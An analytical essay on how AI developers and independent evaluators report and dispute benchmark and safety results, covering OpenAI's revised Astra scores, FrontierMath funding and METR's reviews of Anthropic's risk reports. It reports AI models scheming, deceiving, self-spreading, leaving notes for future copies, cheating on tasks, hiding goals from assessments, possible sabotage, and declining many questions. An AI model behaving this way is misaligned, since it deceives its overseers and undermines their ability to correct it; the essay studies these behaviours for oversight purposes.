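The post first appeared shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time. OpenAI took it down and reposted it later that afternoon, and most readers saw only the second version. The company first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then that it was an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

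The first archived copy, from 2:23 p.m., gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, meaning how often it made things up in OpenAI's internal test. The figure was still 4.2% at 3:11 p.m. By 5:20 p.m. it was 2%. On the evening of September 4, when Fortune published its article, it was 4.2% again. Several other results changed too, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and two of Anthropic's models:

| Result | First version | Changed to | Evening of September 4 | Effect of the first change |
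|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Favoured Astra |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Favoured Sol |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | Favoured Astra |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Favoured Astra |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported | Favoured Astra |
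| Sol, OpenAI's version of the ExploitBench hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review | Favoured Sol |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported | Favoured Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported | Favoured Anthropic |

Astra's own mathematics score stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the live post, up from 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch.

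OpenAI's spokesperson said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. The company had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users. It was considering restoring Sol's ExploitBench score of 5.5% because the 11.5% score came from a reasoning level it does not sell.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also complained that the system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model version, the harness and the marking are often still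 changing in the days before a launch. But Chen still wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score.

Because the number of items in the hallucination test is missing, readers cannot tell whether chance is a plausible explanation for the fall from 4.2% to 2%. Chance could account for it if the test had 200 items, but would be a poor explanation if it had 1,000. In that case, something about the test or the model had probably changed.

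The mathematics scores are easier to judge because they all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. If the test had 41 problems, Fable 5.1's score went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. With so few problems, the run error is about four points for a model that solves 83% of them, so two runs could easily differ by chance as much as the first two scores do. Chance can explain the size of the change but not why OpenAI made it. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so it may have switched sources instead of rerunning the test. Noise this large also gives a company a wider range of results to choose from. Publishing the lowest of three such runs for a rival would understate the rival's score by about 3.5 points on average.

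Four of the eight changes in the table favoured Astra and four favoured another model, so they do not show a consistent bias. But eight changes are too few to rule one out, and they were not independent of one another. A hurried launch explains them at least as well as a plan to make Astra look better, especially since OpenAI soon reversed the changes that favoured Astra most.

OpenAI did disclose another way it chose among results. It stated on the announcement page that each score was the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. If a model had the same true score at six levels and OpenAI ran each once, with 2 points of noise, the highest result would be 2.5 points too high on average. An outsider who tested one level would then tend to get a lower score, even if everything else were the same.

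OpenAI was still correcting Astra's results weeks later. On September 22, it revised the HealthBench values because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Corrections that include dates and reasons are close to what Chen asked for, and they let readers tell whether a developer was fixing an error or looking for a better number.

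### Choosing which tests to show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark that eleven developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted across 139 releases, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. AIME 2025, the most popular, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers therefore could not use the announcements to compare different companies' models on most of these benchmarks.

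Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. A company that writes a test decides which skills count, and may write it with its model's strengths in mind. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety. Developers usually publish safety results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues left out because they were studying what companies advertise to the public.

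A company can make its model look better by choosing which test results to publish. Suppose two models have the same average score across 20 benchmarks, but the differences between their scores on individual benchmarks have a standard deviation of 4 points. If each company publishes only the five benchmarks where its model leads by the most, each model will appear to lead by nearly 5 points on average. If the differences reflect real strengths, an outsider who reruns all ten comparisons will confirm them.

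There are innocent reasons for the variety, since benchmarks become too easy and new abilities need new tests. Baack and colleagues did not have the results that companies chose not to publish, so they could not measure how much this choice made the models look better. An outsider could measure this only by choosing the benchmarks before seeing any scores and testing every model on all of them.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

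The developer may also pay for the benchmark that an outsider uses. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, the benchmark in the dispute over o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns these problems and could see all the questions and answers except the answers to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside as a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it may not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

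The public learned of OpenAI's role only on the day the company announced o3. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that role, and first disclosed it in a footnote to its paper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and a post on the forum LessWrong said they had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

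Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with contributors. Many did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although Epoch AI's agreement had never stopped it from telling them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI added that it should have pushed harder for the right to be transparent from the start.

OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on the holdout set. If the model scored much lower on the holdout problems than on the rest, that would suggest it had benefited from seeing the answers. With only 50 holdout problems, the test would miss small benefits. If a model solved 25% of the other 250, its holdout score would have to fall to about 12% before chance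 became an unlikely explanation.

Owning the benchmark problems gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat, but there is no evidence that it did. OpenAI's funding also did not stop Epoch AI from later publishing a score for o3 much lower than OpenAI's own, even though OpenAI had commissioned further problems. Keeping the sponsorship secret was still harmful, because readers and contributors could not take it into account when the benchmark appeared.

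### When a low score is the convenient one

A developer wants high scores for abilities that it can sell, such as programming. But a high score for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Its policy then required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply until the safeguards were in place. The company also uses significant computing power to monitor Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let the model use tools.

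A developer can get a low score on a dangerous ability without lying or discarding a result if it stops trying to draw out the model's best performance once the score is comfortably below the threshold. This is harder to detect than publishing the best of five runs, because there is no unreported result to find.

Developers' incentives are not always clear. OpenAI published the Critical rating despite the drawbacks for the company, which suggests that developers do not always play down danger. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows how capable the model is, which may attract customers who defend computer systems.

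Still, the reversal provides a way to test for bias. Unlike chance, bias gives gaps a consistent direction, but so does better elicitation. Let e be the developer's average advantage from better elicitation and b its average bias towards convenient results. If both are the same size for the two kinds of test, then:

average gap on advertised abilities = e + b

average gap on dangerous abilities = e − b

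The bias, b, is half the difference between the two gaps. For example, if developers reported scores 3 points higher than outsiders did on programming and 1 point lower on hacking, b would be 2 points and e would be 1 point.

There are too few published results to run this test. For advertised abilities, the GPQA Diamond comparison covers only seven developers' scores. If individual gaps had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an analyst would need about 50 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting an average bias of one point. For dangerous abilities, there are hardly any comparable results, because developers and outsiders usually run different tests and often publish a judgement instead of a score. The evidence so far does not show how much bias contributes to developers' slightly higher scores on GPQA Diamond, or whether developers understate danger.

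Medical researchers have much more data on the same problem. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies comparing drug and device trials paid for by manufacturers with trials funded in other ways. The manufacturers' trials were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. A manufacturer can run a sound trial and still gain an advantage by choosing a weak rival treatment or a convenient measure of success, much as an AI developer can by choosing benchmarks. The review had too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship made a difference to results on harmful side effects.

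### What outsiders stand to gain or lose

Outside evaluators depend on developers for early access and confidential information. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse to cooperate next time and may have some influence over the report itself.

METR has been unusually open about its terms with developers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, which METR said was not true of any other report on its website. Lucas Sato of METR later said that it had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of these cuts affected the conclusions or the tone.

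OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR had not changed any conclusion in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

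METR obtained better terms for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies could withhold their own confidential information but had no right to approve the public report. Until a company had approved any of that information for publication, it could also leave without METR disclosing that it had left. This could have the same effect as private versions on LMArena, because if a company that expected a bad result had left, readers would see only the companies that stayed and would not know that one was missing.

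The report also describes a subtler influence, METR's need for good working relationships, which affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions such as which redactions to challenge. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but if evaluators demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, a report will favour the company even when every sentence in it is true. METR stood by its conclusions, including the uncomfortable judgement that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations of their own.

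Independent evaluators also depend on others for funding. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free model access from developers, which can be worth a lot, judging by the list price of ARC Prize's Astra runs. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Donations remove the pressure to please a customer, but donors who are worried about AI may be more pleased by evidence of danger than by reassuring results.

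Some outside evaluators also work with the companies they assess. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on tests that appear in the Astra system card, and it also publishes a comparison of safeguards in which OpenAI's Astra models do well. Readers of the ranking should know about this relationship, though it does not make the comparison wrong.

Independent evaluators can have the opposite incentive, because finding that a famous score is far too high attracts more interest than confirming it. Epoch AI published its finding that most developers' GPQA scores were about right, but the dispute over o3 drew much more coverage. Well-known disagreements are therefore selected partly for their size, and a reader who knows only these cases will overestimate how common large gaps are.

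### Government tests of rival countries' models

Governments also have interests in the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American technology. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and check whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were behind American models in performance, cost and security.

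When evaluators used a common method to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The government's interest is a reason to check these results, not to dismiss them. Some officials could also benefit from results that favor Chinese models, because evidence that those models are catching up could support tighter export controls. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other evaluators can repeat the security tests without permission from either government. But repeating the tests would not correct for CAISI's choice of what to test. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese models were likely to do worst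 on that test however carefully CAISI ran it.

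## When a developer and a reviewer disagree about safety

Even evaluators with nothing to gain would disagree about safety, because the same evidence can support more than one conclusion. A developer's case for releasing a model usually consists of test results, an argument based on them and a conclusion, such as that the risk is very low. A reviewer can dispute any of these while accepting the others.

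Suppose a company searches its model for hidden aims, finds none, and concludes that the model is safe to release. A reviewer can dispute the result if they repeat the search and find something. If they also find nothing, they can still dispute what the result shows, because they think the search would miss a model that was hiding its aims. Someone who accepts both the result and the company's estimate of a 1% risk might still dispute the conclusion because they think 1% is too high. A reviewer can also reject the company's argument but reach the same conclusion for other reasons, as METR did twice when it reviewed Anthropic's reports in early 2026.

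### How much a clean result proves

A test that finds nothing wrong is only as reassuring as its chance of finding something. Let m be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous trait. Let s be the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it would reveal the trait if the trait were there. If harmless models always pass, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a clean result:

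probability of the trait = m(1 − s) / (1 − ms)

Suppose a developer and a reviewer both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model has the trait. The developer believes the test would catch the trait nine times in ten, so a clean result lowers its estimate to 0.5%. The reviewer believes the test would catch it three times in ten, so its estimate falls only to 3.6%, about seven times as high as the developer's, even though they agree on what the test found.

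Suppose the reviewer had started at 0.5%, perhaps because the public had already used the model for weeks without trouble. The reviewer would end at 0.35% and be less worried than the developer, despite trusting the test much less.

A clean result doesn't show how likely the test is to detect the trait when it is present. A developer can estimate this by training the trait into a copy of the model and checking whether the test finds it, but a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

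### Two exchanges in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published a warning from Apollo Research in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing that version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it. The model had tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

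Anthropic did not dispute the results, and its own tests of early versions had found similar behaviour. It attributed the behaviour largely to a training fault that made the model too ready to follow harmful instructions, and said it had mostly corrected the fault before release. The disagreement was therefore about whether evidence from the early version supported any conclusion about the released one. Anthropic's explanation was plausible, but the evidence that the problem had gone came only from Anthropic, whereas an outside reviewer had
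documented the problem itself.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested how often models make up facts and found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered many more questions but also gave more wrong answers.

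Both companies could accept those figures and still disagree about which behaviour was better. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions, 20 correctly and 10 wrongly, while another answers 90, 50 correctly and 40 wrongly. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, their net values are 20 − 10c and 50 − 40c. These are equal when c is 1, and more testing would not settle the choice of c. The first model is better for a doctor checking a dose, where c is large, and the second is better for someone who wants ideas and will check them, where c is small.

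### METR's review of the sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models or quietly doing poor work on safety research. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

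METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the company had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR found the information sufficient wherever it rated it. Its other two ratings often diverged:

| METR's view of the claim | No significant problem with the reasoning | Significant problem with the reasoning |
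|---|---|---|
| Agree | 8 claims | 2 claims |
| Mostly agree | 0 | 4 claims |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 claim |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 |

METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of the fifteen claims but rejected none of them. One of the seven was the overall conclusion, which METR accepted.

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations meant to find them. In the formula, METR thought s was lower than Anthropic did. It expected the model to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, which is called evaluation awareness, and it knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. For example, while measuring the model's time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it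 had not checked the two models in quite the same way. None of this behaviour was as serious as a hidden plan, but it suggested that the assessment might have missed other things.

METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had reasoned that hidden reasoning should help with mathematics more than with most subjects, so a reassuring result in mathematics should apply elsewhere. METR disagreed, because a model deciding whether to cheat has an obvious use for reasoning that nobody can read.

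METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. It said it would otherwise have been less confident. That record is good evidence that the model has no dramatic new capabilities that ordinary users can bring out, but it is weaker evidence against a flaw planted in code for a later model to use, because such a flaw could go unnoticed for much longer.

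### What Anthropic changed after the review

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had considered misalignment mainly as a product of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, although it could also arise at other stages. The other asked Anthropic to state more clearly, and if possible in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

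METR withdrew or softened other objections because of private answers that Anthropic did not add to the report. In one case, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of detail about the scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then gave more detail, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue to minor.

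Private information could also raise new doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments were flawed and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but METR also came to think it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

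Not every objection led to a change. Anthropic's earlier pilot report, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), made its conclusion conditional on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale. Anthropic left this condition out of the 2026 report, and METR still wanted it restored after the revision because another company might have weaker safeguards.

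METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original February draft instead of the later one. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know how far apart the two sides were, because once a developer has rewritten its report to answer a reviewer, the final documents will show more agreement than there was at the start.

### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's other review that spring, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of AI causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher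 within three months.

Eleven employees said this was unlikely. Three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It summarised the survey by saying that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

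In its March review of the sabotage report, METR relied on Anthropic's description of the answers and wrote that all five had changed theirs. It found the error only while working on the second review, when Anthropic gave it a fuller description showing that one of them had never directly answered the question. The correct count was fifteen people who thought the chance was below 50% and one who had not answered. METR (2026) rated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

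The survey's response scale was a bigger weakness than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

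The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the fifteen respondents at random, their unanimous answer would have been compatible with up to 18% of staff disagreeing (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). METR also disliked the framing, because a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic messaged people who answered "likely" but not those who answered "unlikely", so the follow-up could correct misreadings of the question in only one direction. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but the procedure would have lowered the count of "likely" answers even if everyone was honest.

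METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because it had its own test results, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. Anthropic did not have that evidence from public use when it released the model in February. METR's agreement in the spring is good evidence that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds for saying so at the time.

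METR still disputed one of Anthropic's premises, that the risk was low as long as AI could not fully automate research. It argued that AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this could greatly speed up AI development without meeting Anthropic's test of full automation.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

By August 2026 Anthropic had redefined its threshold for the automation of AI research in terms of how much AI was accelerating the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new definition. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other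 inputs.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

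METR was right about the wording. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. A reader who learned only that the figure was below 2 could have wrongly assumed a comfortable margin.

METR then made its own assessment, published on November 5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying benchmark scores for unreleased models, staffing figures and data on training. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

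The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Several other figures circulated at the same time, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Whose estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Anthropic's public report, August | Acceleration of its research due to AI |
| 1.97 | METR, from Anthropic's private figures | Acceleration implied by one leading indicator |
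| 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis | Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's alternative analyses | The same growth under other assumptions about task difficulty |
| 1.4 | METR | The same growth with other companies' models included |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | Most of METR's team | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, using all the evidence |
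| About 12 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | How much faster they felt they did their own work |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of its alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the choice of analysis adds a good deal more uncertainty. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

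The figure of 12 comes from polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Anthropic (2026) gave an earlier figure, reporting that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Cotra explains how staff could be working about ten times faster while capabilities improve only twice as fast. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

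rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

Without more computing for experiments, the desired two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour, because labour must rise by the square of the increase. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. The model is very simple, and its result depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing matter equally. Still, it shows that the polls and METR's estimate do not have to conflict.

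### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed. Someone with the same numbers could reasonably have disagreed.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. This would meet the threshold if it requires the pace to double mainly because of AI, but not if it requires AI to double the pace alone.

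The comparison period also matters. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, but METR's baseline covers the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20% higher than that baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

METR disagreed with Anthropic more about whether its models had crossed an early warning threshold than about how dangerous they were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold to notice a change before it becomes dangerous.

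Anthropic soon changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the research is going. METR's report may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

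### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say where something was missing and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

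Readers can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9 in some detail, but not the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for it. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement is of limited use to the public, since both rely on evidence that nobody else can see.

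Access to the unreleased models affected the findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with the first Mythos model rather than a lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less believable, so an outsider who had tested every public model perfectly could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

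A reviewer with less access may be able to publish more freely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. The team with deep access learned much more but could show readers less of it.

News reports sometimes obscured another limit on the finding. Chan and Huamani (2026) open *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. They explain further down that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's models are improving as quickly at work that is harder to score.

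### Do developers' reports support their safety claims?

METR could question Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down. In 2025, the most common fault in developers' safety reports was that they gave test scores and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion.

OpenAI's system card for o3 described four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three, which looks like evidence of danger. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though they were close. It did not say what results would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons,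 but it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or how it had weighed the tests against one another.

Weak elicitation made the conclusions harder to trust. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap is ten times the 0.03 improvement Anthropic measured in the next Claude model. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research, one model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

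In each of these cases, the developer's first figure understated the most its model could do. The developer's incentive to find little danger could explain this, but so could carelessness. Critics chose these examples because they were striking, so the examples do not show how common the problem was. A poor argument can also have a true conclusion, as METR found with Opus 4.6.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the same three companies' reports more systematically, using STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Two analysts rated most of the tests independently and settled differences with a third analyst's help, and the companies could comment on the ratings.

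For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one company disclosed at least part of the required information, but individual tests were less well documented. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. None of the three reports included an example question, a full description of the elicitation or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

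Reed and colleagues also found a case in which the test format may have hidden o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a set of virology problems when asked to pick a single correct answer. The organisation that made the test later used the harder standard version, in which models must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

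The study supports the complaint that companies did not explain their conclusions. It does not show how far the companies underestimated their models, because it measured only what they disclosed. Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, chosen from companies that were already among the most open, so the average report was probably worse. They acknowledge that reasonable people could rate some items differently.

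Reporting seems to have improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, though nobody has yet published a comparable check of the latest system cards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on limitations and divides its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, so a reviewer can say exactly which step is weak, as METR did earlier with the sabotage report. One weakness from 2025 remained in March 2026, when METR complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

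### Whether companies act on outsiders' findings

A reviewer's objection may lead to a safer model, a better-written report or nothing at all. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what companies have said publicly in response to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

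Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had been taken up in public policy, but only one case involved binding action.

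The 86% measures missing documentation, and companies may have acted on some of those findings. A company might fix a flaw without crediting the evaluator, or keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. It might already have found the problem itself, as Anthropic had with the early version of Claude Opus 4. Or it might have answered the evaluator privately, as Anthropic did with several of METR's objections.

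Let u be the share of the undocumented cases in which the company did act. Then:

share of findings acted on = 14% + 86% × u

The total is 14% if companies acted on none of those cases and 57% if they acted on half. The public record cannot narrow this range much, because a company that ignored a serious warning looks the same from outside as one that quietly fixed the problem. Even the documented 14% may include measures that did not work.

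A company may also have had good reasons to reject a finding, since outside evaluators make mistakes too. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the results. It models these on the oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. If companies had to respond publicly to every serious finding, even just to explain why they disagreed, readers could tell whether a company had considered a finding and rejected it or had ignored it.

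## When both sides agree because they share the same error

When a developer and an independent evaluator report nearly the same score, their agreement is good confirmation only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If both used the same faulty test or relied on the same information, they would probably have agreed whether or not the result was right.

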